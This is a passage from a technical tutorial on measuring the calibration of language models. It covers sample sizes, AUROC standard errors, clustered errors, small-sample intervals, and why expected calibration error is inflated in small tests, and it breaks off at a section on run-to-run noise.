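A model with a Brier score of 0.17 and a gap of 0.1 therefore has a per-item standard deviation of 0.4. The number of items needed for a margin of error $d$ is:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

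With $s = 0.4$, a margin of 0.05 takes about 250 items and a margin of 0.02 takes about 1,540. With 50 items the margin is 0.11, wider than the average gap of 0.09 that Michael and colleagues found across eleven models. The ten answers in the first section had a gap of 0.14 with a standard error of 0.16, so we can't tell from them whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

### AUROC and the shortage of errors

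AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so its precision depends on the number of each. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave the usual formula for its standard error. They wrote for radiologists, who rate how likely each scan is to show disease, but the calculation is the same for confidence in answers. With $A$ for the AUROC, $n_R$ for the number of right answers and $n_W$ for the number of wrong ones:

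$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_R-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_W-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_R\,n_W}}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two randomly chosen right answers both have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. $Q_2$ is the probability that one right answer has higher confidence than two wrong ones. An analyst can count both from the data after a test. For planning, Hanley and McNeil offer shortcuts that need only the expected AUROC:

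$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A} \qquad\qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Suppose a model answers 250 items, gets 230 right and 20 wrong, and has an AUROC of 0.75. Then $Q_1$ is 0.600, $Q_2$ is 0.643 and $A^2$ is 0.5625, so:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1875 + 229 \times 0.0375 + 19 \times 0.0804}{230 \times 20}} \approx 0.047$$

The 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.84, a width of about 0.19. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 20 wrong answers. Even with unlimited right answers, the standard error would fall only to 0.043.

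The true standard error may well be larger. The shortcuts come from a model in which the higher-scoring group is also more spread out. If right answers bunch near a confidence of 1 while wrong answers are scattered below, applying the formula to doubt (1 minus confidence) is more realistic. Wrong answers are then the higher-scoring group, so $n_R$ and $n_W$ swap places. This raises the standard error to 0.065 and the width of the interval to 0.25. The swap matters for accurate models but makes no difference when right and wrong answers are equal in number.

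*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the shortcuts with DeLong's method, which uses all the individual scores, on 40 sets of drug-screening results. The estimates agreed closely. They differed most in the sets with the fewest active compounds, 8 and 16, where DeLong's estimate is itself unreliable.

The next table gives the number of items needed for a margin of error of 0.05 when the AUROC is 0.75.

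| Accuracy | Items if right answers are more spread out | Items if wrong answers are more spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 360 | 360 |
| 0.80 | 440 | 690 |
| 0.90 | 715 | 1,300 |
| 0.95 | 1,280 | 2,530 |
| 0.98 | 3,010 | 6,230 |

At accuracies of 90% and above, the item counts in each column correspond to a nearly constant number of wrong answers, 60 to 70 in the middle column and 125 to 130 in the last. More accurate models need more items to reach that number because they make mistakes less often. A model that gets 90% of GPQA Diamond right makes about 20 errors on its 198 questions, so its AUROC is about as uncertain as in the worked example. One of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested made nine errors on 100 questions. If its AUROC were 0.75, the standard error of that AUROC would be between 0.07 and 0.10.

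When accuracy is high, item scores vary less, so the same number of items gives a smaller margin of error for the overconfidence gap, but the model also has less room to be overconfident. A model that is 98% accurate and always fully confident has a gap of only 0.02. Measuring that gap to within 0.01 takes about 750 items, of which the model would get about 15 wrong.

Using harder items can produce more errors, but the AUROC then measures how well the model's confidence separates correct from incorrect answers on hard questions, which may differ from how well it does so on ordinary ones.

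### Pseudo-values and item blocks

The jackknife gets around AUROC's lack of item scores by measuring how much each item contributes to the overall result. An analyst leaves out one item at a time and recalculates the metric. If $\hat\theta$ is the metric on all $n$ items and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ is its value without item $i$, the pseudo-value of item $i$ is:

$$v_i = n\hat\theta - (n-1)\hat\theta_{-i}$$

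For a simple average such as the Brier score, an item's pseudo-value is its own score. AUROC has no per-item score, so the pseudo-value serves as a substitute. In the ten-answer table, the AUROC is 0.6875. Without item 5, the wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence, it rises to 0.8056. The pseudo-value of item 5 is therefore 10 × 0.6875 − 9 × 0.8056, or about −0.375. Item 1, a right answer with the same confidence, has a pseudo-value of 1.025. Pseudo-values can fall outside the range of the metric, so they mean little individually. But the ten average 0.6875, and dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{10}$ gives a standard error of 0.19. The Hanley-McNeil shortcuts give 0.17 or 0.18, depending on which group is more spread out.

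Once every model has a pseudo-value for every item under every prompt, the table has the same form as a table of item-level Brier scores, so an analyst can estimate the variance components in the same way. Medical imaging researchers have an established method for this, called the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a study of dental X-rays, applied it by leaving out each of 56 cases in turn and recalculating each reader's AUROC under each image filter. It treated readers and cases as crossed random effects and filters as fixed effects. In a calibration study, items would replace cases, prompts would replace readers, and models would replace filters.

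The related Obuchowski-Rockette model applies analysis of variance to the AUROC values themselves. As *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* explains, readers who see the same cases have correlated errors, so the model includes the covariances between those errors. Researchers usually estimate these covariances with the jackknife, DeLong's method or the bootstrap, which recalculates AUROC on many random resamples of the cases.

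Using blocks of items is simpler. An analyst might divide 1,000 items at random into ten blocks of 100, calculate every model's AUROC on each block, and treat the block as a facet with ten conditions. The blocks must be the same for every model, so that differences in difficulty between blocks cancel when the models are ranked.

Each block needs at least one right and one wrong answer from every model, which is again a problem for accurate models. A model with 95% accuracy makes no errors in about 36% of blocks of 20 items, but in only 0.6% of blocks of 100. However, larger blocks mean fewer blocks, and ten blocks give only a rough estimate of the variance between them. Pseudo-values avoid this trade-off and are usually the better choice for AUROC. Expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to handle with either method because its average value changes with the number of items.

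### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that items are independent draws, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. If a passage confuses a model, the model may be confidently wrong on every question about it, so five such mistakes are weaker evidence of overconfidence than five confident mistakes on unrelated passages.

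Miller introduced a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, to language-model evaluation. With $d_{gi}$ for the difference between the score on item $i$ of group $g$ and the overall mean:

$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}} = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{g}\,\sum_{i<j} d_{gi}\,d_{gj}$$

The extra term takes every pair of items in the same group and multiplies the two scores' differences from the average. A pair adds to the error if both scores are on the same side of the average, and subtracts from it if they are on opposite sides. If scores within a group are unrelated, these products tend to cancel and leave the ordinary standard error. Each group counts as a single item when its scores are identical.

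Miller calculated the correction for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors shows how many independent questions would have been equally informative.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
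|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 |

RACE-H is a much smaller reading test than DROP, but it provides almost three times as much independent information. These ratios are for ordinary performance scores and could differ for Brier scores, but the same formula works with squared differences as the item scores. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates clustered standard errors from a table of item scores and can also group repeated answers to the same item. For AUROC, an analyst can leave out a whole passage at a time when calculating pseudo-values, or keep each passage within one block.

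Before a test, the design effect predicts how much grouping will cost. With $m$ items per group, it multiplies the variance by:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in item scores that comes from differences between groups. Suppose 200 items consist of 40 passages with five questions each, and $\rho$ is 0.2. The design effect is then 1.8, so the example's standard error for the Brier score rises from 0.020 to 0.027. The 200 items give about as much precision as 111 independent items.

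*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested such predictions on real results. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, generates many variants of each mathematics problem from a template. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, a small mathematics model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The intraclass correlation was 0.74, so extra variants of a template added little information. The intraclass correlation was only about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks grouped by software project.

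The design effect predicts that the standard deviation will be 2.8 times as large with ten templates as with 100, but Qiu measured a ratio of 3.5 on held-out problems. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. Each draw of 100 included a large share of the available templates, so these draws varied less than the formula predicts. Accounting for the limited supply brought the prediction to within about 1% of the measured ratio.

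Correcting for groups after the test works badly when there are very few groups. Qiu built 95% intervals by resampling whole templates, and with ten templates the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. For the programming tasks, the same method produced intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because a single project provides no information about differences between projects. Ordinary intervals widened using an intraclass correlation estimated from other data contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time. It is therefore better to collect items from many sources than to rely on a correction.

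Subject categories do not always need the correction. When Qiu drew problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ordinary intervals contained the true score 99% of the time if the mix of subjects and difficulty levels was fixed, but they did poorly if the mix changed from draw to draw. Similarly, if a new version of Confidence Bench kept its equal mix of four categories, the choice of categories would add no error.

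### Intervals for small samples

The 1.96 in the usual interval relies on the average being roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, because the error bars are usually much too narrow. For example, if a model gets 30 out of 30 items right with full confidence, every item has a Brier score of 0, so the estimated standard error is also 0. But a model with a 5% error rate would get 30 in a row right about one time in five.

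*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares methods for tests of 15 to 100 items, using simulated scores and samples from real benchmarks. The resulting Python package, evalstats, chooses an interval based on the type of score.

For accuracy, where each item is right or wrong, evalstats uses the Wilson interval. In simulations with 15 items, the Wilson interval contained the true value 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the ordinary t-interval, which widens the normal interval slightly to allow for a small sample. For the model that answered all 30 items correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 0.89 to 1.

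evalstats uses a logit-t interval for scores that can take any value within fixed limits, such as squared differences. This method converts the mean $m$ to $\log(m/(1-m))$, calculates a t-interval on that scale and converts the endpoints back, so the interval cannot go below 0 or above 1. Suppose 30 items give a Brier score of 0.10 with the example's variance of 0.082. The ordinary t-interval runs from −0.01 to 0.21, which includes impossible negative values, while the logit-t interval runs from 0.03 to 0.27. The same method works for the overconfidence gap once you rescale it from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1.

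In Arawjo's simulations with continuous scores, the t-interval contained the true mean on average 88% of the time at 15 items and 94% at 100, while the logit-t interval stayed at about 95%. In the worst combination of score distribution and sample size, coverage was 38% for the t-interval and 90% for the logit-t interval. An accurate, confident model is likely to be one of the harder cases for the t-interval, because its squared differences are nearly all close to 0 with a few close to 1.

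Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. Resampling cannot produce a kind of error that the original sample lacks. With 15 items, standard bootstrap intervals contained the true mean of continuous scores only 86% of the time. evalstats reports no statistics below 15 items.

These recommendations cover averages, so they don't directly apply to AUROC. Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval when the AUROC is close to 1 and few pairs are in the wrong order. For example, if a model has an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 items, with ten wrong answers, and its confidence varies more among the wrong answers than the right ones, the standard error is about 0.048. A symmetric interval would reach 1.04, above the maximum of 1. An interval calculated on the logit scale runs from 0.72 to 0.99, so in this case 200 items are too few to show whether the model's confidence separates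 right answers from wrong ones moderately well or almost perfectly.

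## Why expected calibration error is inflated in small samples

Expected calibration error (ECE) is almost always above zero on a finite test, even for a perfectly calibrated model. The ten answers in the first section had an ECE of 0.18. A perfectly calibrated model that gave the same ten confidences would also get an ECE of 0.18 on average, so that score is not evidence of miscalibration.

The bin with five answers at 0.9 confidence would add nothing to ECE only if exactly 90% of them were right, which is impossible with five answers. The nearest possible accuracies are 0.8 and 1, both 0.1 away from 0.9. Over all possible outcomes, the average gap between a calibrated model's accuracy and its confidence is 0.12 in this bin, 0.21 in the bin with three answers and 0.29 in the bin with two. Weighting these gaps by each bin's share of the answers gives an expected ECE of 0.18.

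In the overconfidence gap, chance misses above and below the target cancel, but in ECE misses in both directions raise the score.

### The size of the inflation

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives $n_b$ answers with a confidence of about $p$, and they all fall in one bin. The bin's accuracy is $p$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_b}$. Unless the bin is very small, the miss is roughly normally distributed around zero. The average absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times its standard deviation:

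$$\text{average miss} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_b}}$$

If $N$ answers are spread evenly over $K$ bins, each bin holds $N/K$ of them. The spurious ECE, which a perfectly calibrated model gets by chance, is then about $0.8\sqrt{K\,p(1-p)/N}$. The next table uses ten bins and assumes $p(1-p) = 0.21$, the value at a confidence of 0.7, for every bin.

| Items | Items per bin | Spurious ECE |
|---|---|---|
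| 100 | 10 | 0.116 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.012 |

Getting the spurious ECE down to 0.02 takes about 3,300 items, and 0.01 takes about 13,400. Doubling the number of bins doubles these figures.

Subtracting the spurious ECE from a measured score would not give the true value, because the inflation depends on how miscalibrated the model is. If a bin's real gap is large compared with the noise, chance rarely changes its direction, so chance misses mostly cancel. This table assumes 200 items in ten equal bins, the same $p(1-p)$, and the same real gap in every bin:

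| True ECE | Average measured ECE | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.041 |
| 0.10 | 0.118 | 0.018 |
| 0.20 | 0.202 | 0.002 |

A developer who reduced a model's true ECE from 0.05 to zero would see the measured value fall by only 0.009 on average. In simulations, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) also found that the bias grew as the true error shrank and was largest for perfectly calibrated models (*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*). They generated the data from curves fitted to the confidence and accuracy of ten image classifiers, so they knew the true error.

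In the Confidence Bench results given earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECE of 0.069 on 200 questions. A perfectly calibrated model's expected Brier score equals its average $p(1-p)$, so the model's Brier score of 0.103 can be used to estimate that average. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model with this Brier score would have a spurious ECE of 0.018 if all its answers fell in one bin and 0.057 if they were spread evenly, with other distributions falling in between. Averaging three runs doesn't remove the inflation, because every run's ECE is inflated. The four best ECEs in those results range from 0.067 to 0.078, so their order is weak evidence about which model is best calibrated.

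### Coarse bins hide real errors

Using fewer bins reduces the inflation but causes ECE to understate miscalibration. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.6 to 0.8. A model gets 78% right when it gives a confidence of 0.62, and 62% right when it gives 0.78. If it gives the two confidences equally often, the bin's accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.70. The bin adds nothing to ECE, although each confidence is off by 0.16.

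Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. For an image classifier tested on 25,000 images, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

A finite test therefore has two opposing errors, and measured ECE can be too high or too low. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive an upper limit on their combined size for bins of equal width:

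$$\text{average error} \le \frac{1+L}{K} + \sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2}{N}}$$

The first term is the error from coarse bins. $L$ is the steepest slope of the curve of accuracy against confidence, so the formula assumes that accuracy doesn't jump between nearby confidences. The second term is the sampling error, which grows with the number of bins. The limit is lowest when $K$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/3}$, and it then shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$. Halving the limit takes eight times as many items, compared with four times for the standard error of a Brier score.

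The formula is more useful for this rate than for planning a test. With 1,000 items and a slope of 1, its lowest value is about 0.27, larger than most ECEs anyone would want to measure.

Coarse bins are less of a problem for stated confidence. If a model only ever gives 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1, each value can have its own bin, so overconfidence at one value can't cancel underconfidence at another within a bin. Token confidence can take almost any value, so some binning or smoothing is unavoidable.

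### Corrections and what they assume

It is easier to correct the squared version of ECE, which averages the squared gap in each bin instead of the absolute gap. Chance adds $p(1-p)/n_b$ to a calibrated bin's squared gap on average, and an analyst can estimate this amount from the bin's accuracy and subtract it:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

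This debiased estimator comes from weather forecasting. In the ten-answer example, the model got four of five right at 0.9 confidence, one of three at 0.7 and one of two at 0.4. The uncorrected squared error is 0.047, and the correction subtracts 0.103, which leaves −0.056. A true squared error can't be negative, so the result means the ten answers show no sign of miscalibration.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the correction also reduces the number of items needed to estimate the squared calibration error to within half its true value. Without the correction, that number is roughly proportional to the number of bins; with it, the number is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of bins. Going from 10 bins to 40 therefore quadruples the items needed without the correction but only doubles them with it. The debiased estimator assumes that items are independent and that every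 bin has at least two answers. It does not correct for errors that coarse bins hide.

One proposed correction for ordinary ECE uses simulation. The analyst draws new accuracies at random around each bin's observed accuracy, averages the resulting ECEs, and subtracts the amount by which this average exceeds the measured ECE from the measured ECE. The correction brought estimates closer to the truth on two image datasets, but it was proposed without a proof that it works in general. For a perfectly calibrated model, it removes only about 41% of the inflation, because the simulation treats chance gaps between confidence and accuracy in the data as real. With ten bins and 1,000 items, the spurious ECE would fall from 0.037 to about 0.021.

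Roelofs and colleagues recommend giving every bin the same number of answers instead of the same width. Equal-count bins had less bias in all their comparisons, but they tested only the squared version of ECE. There, a bin with three answers adds as much chance error as a bin with 300 at the same accuracy, so nearly empty bins inflate the estimate a lot. In ordinary ECE, nearly empty bins add little inflation. If a well-calibrated model's confidences bunch near 1, equal-count bins can even increase the inflation, because they divide the bunched answers among more bins.

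ECE-sweep chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with a few equal-sized bins and adds more until accuracy no longer rises steadily from the lowest-confidence bin to the highest. This assumes that higher confidence never goes with lower accuracy. The paper that introduced the method justifies this assumption for classifiers trained to output probabilities, but it is less secure for a confidence score that a language model writes in its reply. ECE-sweep had the least bias in realistic simulations, but the debiased estimator did better when the simulated model was perfectly calibrated.

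Smoothed estimators replace bins with a moving average. To estimate accuracy at a confidence of 0.73, they average over the answers, giving more weight to those with similar confidence. The analyst still has to choose the width of the average, and a wide average hides errors as coarse bins do. Roelofs and colleagues tested one smoothed estimator against six that use bins. It had the least bias of the seven for perfectly calibrated models, but much more than the others in realistic cases. They suggest that its rule for choosing the width worked for the artificial data its developers had tested it on, but not for realistic confidences.

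Corrections reduce bias, but random error remains. In another of their simulations, detecting a true calibration error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 items with either ordinary bins or ECE-sweep. With fewer than 500 items, both methods reliably detected only errors above 0.10.

### A confidence interval for squared-error ECE

The usual formula for a confidence interval fails for ECE because the estimate behaves differently when the model is calibrated than when it isn't. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) solve this problem for squared ECE in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*. Their estimator calculates the difference between outcome and confidence for each answer, then multiplies the differences for every pair of answers in a bin. If the model is calibrated, the differences are independent and average zero, so their products average zero. If the model is overconfident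 in that bin, both differences tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive.

The random error of this estimator shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a miscalibrated model, and to $1/N$ for a calibrated model with a fixed number of bins. Sun and colleagues derive the estimator's distribution in both cases. They use the miscalibrated case to set the width of the interval and the calibrated case to decide whether the interval should include zero. Taking square roots of the endpoints puts the interval on the same scale as the model's confidences.

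In simulated sets of 100 items, with 1,000 sets for each level of miscalibration, the new method's 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. Bootstrap intervals did so much less often when the true error was small, because resampling adds more chance gaps between confidence and accuracy to those already in the sample. The new method did worse than intended in another check, where the bins were 0.1 wide and most confidences were close to 1. Language models often give confidences like these, so narrower bins are safer.

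The method assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence and that the model hasn't trained on the test items. When Sun and colleagues tested an image classifier on its own training images, the estimated calibration error was close to zero because the classifier was nearly always right and nearly always certain.

They also applied the method to the stated confidence of four language models on the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU. Ordinary ECE with 20 bins was 0.37 for Llama-2-7b-chat and 0.14, 0.09 and 0.07 for three newer models. Only Llama-2-7b-chat was significantly miscalibrated. The other three could be well calibrated, or 100 questions could be too few to detect their miscalibration.

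### Limits that no estimator can avoid

All these methods assume something about how accuracy varies with confidence, and some such assumption is necessary. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) shows that no estimator of ECE is consistent uniformly over all distributions, so no number of items guarantees an accurate estimate for every possible model and set of questions.

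Two imaginary models, both with confidences close to 0.7, illustrate the reason. The first model's answers are each right with probability 0.7, so it is calibrated. The second model's answers are always right at some exact confidence values, such as 0.70013, and always wrong at others, such as 0.70014. About 70% of values are the kind where it is right. This model is badly miscalibrated, because its accuracy at every value is either 0 or 1. But if no exact value occurs more than once in the test, the two models produce the same kind of data.

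*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a lower bound on the unavoidable error. If a model's confidences can take any value in some range around $c$, every estimator has a case where its average differs from the true squared ECE by at least $c(1-c)/2$. At $c = 0.7$ this is 0.105, regardless of the number of items. In the example, the true squared errors are about 0 and 0.21, so an estimator that can't distinguish the two models must be wrong by at least half the difference for one of them.

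Real models are unlikely to behave like the second one, so this result doesn't make ECE useless. But it means any error bar on ECE depends on a smoothness assumption, unless the model uses only a limited number of confidence values. Whole-number percentages meet that condition, although a test still needs many answers at each value the model often uses.

ECE can also change abruptly when a model's confidence barely changes. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.75 and gets 75% right has an ECE of zero. If it instead gave 0.7499 to every right answer and 0.7501 to every wrong one, its true ECE would be about 0.375. In 2023, four researchers proposed a measure without such jumps, the distance from calibration. It is the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model perfectly calibrated, which in the second case is at most about 0.0001.

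That distance is also hard to estimate. Qiao (2026) shows in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ items to ensure that the distance measured on a sample exceeds the true distance by no more than $\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes eight times as many items. This guarantee covers only overestimates. To rule out underestimates as well, the number of items must grow with the number of different questions the test could have included.

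Rossellini and colleagues had described the distance as much easier to estimate, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Qiao's result rules out that rate for the distance, but the rate does hold for a related measure, smooth calibration error. This is the largest average difference between outcome and confidence that weights varying gradually with confidence can produce. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) lists four properties that a calibration measure should have. Smooth calibration error has three: it is useful for decisions, efficient to measure and stable under small changes in confidence. Gopalan and Hu find that ECE has only the first.

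### Cutoff calibration error and rankECE

People often set a confidence threshold, for example by accepting an answer only if the model's confidence is at least 0.8. Rossellini and colleagues designed cutoff calibration error for this use. For each range of confidences, the analyst adds up outcome minus confidence for the answers in that range and divides by the total number of items. Cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute value across all ranges. For the ten answers, it is 0.16, from the range 0.7 to 0.9. This value is between the overconfidence gap of 0.14 and the ECE of 0.18.

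A small cutoff error guarantees that thresholds work nearly as well as they could. A user might set the threshold according to how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one. Their average loss is then at most twice the cutoff error above the lowest they could reach by first adjusting the confidences without changing their order. A small distance from calibration doesn't guarantee this. The model with confidences of 0.7499 and 0.7501 is very close to calibrated by that measure, but its cutoff error is 0.19, and a threshold of 0.75 would accept all its wrong answers and reject all its right ones.

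Cutoff error needs no bins, and its estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ without any smoothness assumption. The proven upper bound on that estimation error is very loose, about $22/\sqrt{N}$ for 95% certainty, so it guarantees nothing below about 500 items. Because cutoff error is the largest of many absolute values, chance inflates it too. With $p(1-p) = 0.21$, a perfectly calibrated model would have a cutoff error of about 0.07 on 100 items and 0.023 on 1,000, compared with 0.116 and 0.037 for ten-bin ECE.

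In September 2026 Chatterjee and Barber proposed rankECE, which estimates squared ECE without bins. It sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next one, and divides the sum of these products by $N$. Neighbouring answers have nearly the same confidence, so the products average zero for a calibrated model and tend to be positive for a miscalibrated one.

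On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared ECE. It can be too low if accuracy swings up and down many times as confidence rises, but this affects it less than it affects binned estimates. In one of the paper's examples, accuracy alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below confidence for 25 full cycles, so the true squared ECE is 0.04. Ten bins would give at most 0.016 even with unlimited data, while rankECE averages at least 0.038 with 10,000 items.

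rankECE was also tested on four language classifiers that judge whether a product review is positive. It came closer to the reference value than binned estimates did, but those estimates were uncorrected, so the experiment doesn't show whether rankECE beats the debiased estimator. The basic version assumes that no two confidences are equal, so stated confidence needs the extended version that handles ties.

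Small tests remain uninformative even without the inflation. For a calibrated model with $p(1-p) = 0.21$ and 1,000 items, rankECE has a standard deviation of about 0.0066. An estimate must exceed 0.011 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to a typical calibration error of about 0.10. The debiased estimator with ten bins has a standard deviation of about 0.0009, so it could detect an error of about 0.04. Bins are therefore the better choice when accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, and rankECE is safer when it might not.

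### How unequal inflation changes a ranking

Because the inflation in ECE differs between models, as Kumar and colleagues point out, it can change their rankings and put a worse-calibrated model ahead of a better-calibrated one.

One cause is the spread of a model's confidences across bins. Suppose model A always gives a confidence of 0.73 and gets 70% of answers right, so its true ECE is 0.03. Model B also gets 70% right, but spreads its answers evenly over confidences of 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and is perfectly calibrated at each. With 200 items and ten bins of equal width, A fills one bin and B fills six. The average measured ECE is 0.036 for A and 0.057 for B, so A usually ranks higher. B needs about 700 items for its average to match A's. The average Brier score is 0.211 for A and 0.181 for B, which correctly ranks B higher at any number of items.

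Differences in accuracy have a similar effect. If two perfectly calibrated models each spread 1,000 items evenly across ten bins, one with confidences near 0.7 and the other near 0.95, their spurious ECEs are about 0.037 and 0.017. The more accurate model therefore appears about twice as well calibrated as the other.

Models can also differ in the number of scored items, for example if one refuses many questions and the benchmark excludes refusals. If the model with confidences near 0.7 answered only half of the 1,000 questions, its spurious ECE would rise from 0.037 to 0.052.

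Roelofs and colleagues found that bias in ECE can change which method looks best for adjusting a model's confidences. They compared three such methods on each of ten image classifiers. Choosing by ordinary ECE gave the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, while choosing by ECE-sweep did so for seven.

Reliability statistics don't reveal this problem. A model that spreads its confidences widely will do so on any similar set of items, so its ECE will be inflated by a similar amount each time. Split-half reliability and the generalizability coefficient count stable differences in this inflation as real differences between models, so a ranking by ECE can be highly repeatable and still be wrong.

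A simulation can show how much inflation to expect for each model. The analyst keeps the model's confidences, randomly marks each answer right or wrong, using the model's confidence as the probability that it is right, and calculates ECE with the same bins. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the range of ECEs that the model would get if it were perfectly calibrated. If the measured ECE falls inside that range, the test has not shown any miscalibration. If two models' ranges differ by as much as their measured ECEs do, the difference in ECE is not good evidence that one is better calibrated.

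## Random variation between runs of the same model

Because a language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, the same prompt can produce different responses. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If one token has a probability of 60% and the only other option has 40%, the first token's probability rises to 69%. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token.

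A new run can change the model's answer, its confidence, or both. Replacing one wrong answer with another at the same confidence leaves the calibration score unchanged, but replacing a right answer with a wrong one at 0.9 confidence raises the squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from 0.01 to 0.81. A change in confidence alone usually matters much less. If the answer stays right, a drop in confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the squared difference only from 0.01 to 0.04.

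### Run noise and question noise

Wang separates the two kinds of noise with the law of total variance. Write $A(x,\varepsilon)$ for a model's score on question $x$ in run $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A] = \text{Var}_x\bigl[\text{E}_\varepsilon[A]\bigr] + \text{E}_x\bigl[\text{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\bigr]$$

The first term, question noise, measures how much the model's long-run average score varies from one question to the next. The second term, run noise, is the variance between runs of the same question, averaged over all questions. Averaging $K$ runs of each question divides the run noise by $K$ and leaves the question noise unchanged.

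In the invented example, with one model and one prompt, the four components that involve items total 0.062, which is the question noise, and the seed component is 0.02, which is the run noise. Repeats reduce only the run noise, so even unlimited repeats would shrink the standard error by only 13%.

Real measurements can be close to this. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under two prompts. On average, about 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs. Unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model with the most run noise.

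On MATH500, by contrast, Wang found more run noise than question noise, using about 1,000 responses from each model to each question. When two models were compared on the same questions, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half that from run noise. Run noise therefore typically made up at least 80% of the variance in a single-run difference between models, and averaging over enough runs would typically cut the standard error by more than half.

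The two results are compatible. Wang measured differences between models, where the effect of questions that are hard for both cancels out, while Zhou and colleagues measured each model's score on its own. Temperature also affects the balance between question noise and run noise. Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.3, which is fairly low. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise was larger at 0.8, although the total was similar. Both studies scored answers as right or wrong, so the balance could be different for calibration scores.

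The usual way to measure run noise is to take the standard deviation of a few whole-run averages, as in the ± column of the Confidence Bench results. This estimate is very imprecise. With three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, so the 0.003 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is compatible with values from about 0.002 to 0.019. Calculating the variance between runs separately for each question and then averaging over questions is much more precise. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the usual estimate was about 500 times that of the per-question estimate.

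An average over $K$ runs still contains some run noise, so the analyst has to subtract the run noise divided by $K$ from the estimate of question noise. When Wang omitted this correction with five responses per question, the estimated question noise in a comparison of two models was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

### What temperature zero hides

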